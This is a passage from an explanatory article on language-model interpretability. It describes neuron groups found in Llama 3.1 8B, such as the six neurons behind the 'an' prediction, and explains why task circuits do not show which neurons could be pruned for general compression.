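The agreement sentences follow a few templates, and words in the same position always have the same role. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary text instead. They scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million passages, linked neurons that often ranked highly on the same passages, and divided the linked neurons into groups.

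They then tested the groups on another 10 million passages. A group counted as explaining a prediction if, in at least one layer, deleting it changed the prediction substantially but deleting nearly all the other MLP neurons did not. Groups of up to 128 neurons met this criterion for 10.3% of passages, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For 3.3% of passages, one group met it in at least 12 layers together.

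One group of six neurons makes the model continue the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The six layers that contain these neurons have 86,016 MLP neurons in total. Deleting the six changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99. When Shilov and colleagues kept only these six and four others that are active on much of the text, the change was 0.053.

So some common behaviors depend on very few neurons, even outside templates. The method could have missed others, because it covers only the last position in each passage and assigns each neuron to just one group per round. Still, for about 90% of passages, it found no small group of neurons that explained even one layer's contribution.

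### Circuits as a guide to compression

When a circuit for one narrow task has only 200 nodes, it is partly true that the model could lose nearly all of its neurons and still do that task. A neuron held at its average always adds the same vector to the MLP's output, so one could delete the neuron and store that vector as a constant. But the constants may have to differ between positions in the sentence, and the attention blocks would still run in full. The smaller model would also be useful only for that task, much like the models that Michaud and colleagues pruned to isolate a skill.

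The neurons outside the circuit vary little in ways that affect this task, but other tasks depend on them. Even specific circuits can't be deleted without harming other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that deleting another task's neurons reduced accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks by 26 to 31%.

A circuit can also leave out neurons that the model needs for every task. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from their Dallas circuit by hand because they were active in every data set and at many positions, and so were of little use for understanding any one task. Three of these are among the four always-active neurons that Shilov and colleagues had to keep in the "an" experiment. Leaving such neurons out makes a circuit easier to interpret, but it is not a reason to delete them from the model.

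The "an" group also shows why scoring neurons one at a time can mislead a pruning method. When only this group and the always-active neurons were kept in its six layers, deleting any one of the group's six neurons hardly changed the prediction. Deleting all six together, however, destroys the behavior. Other groups lack this redundancy. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, deleting a single neuron raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

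Compressing a model for general use requires finding neurons that don't matter to any task, either individually or together. Combining the circuits of many tasks would narrow the search, but only for the behaviors that those tasks cover.
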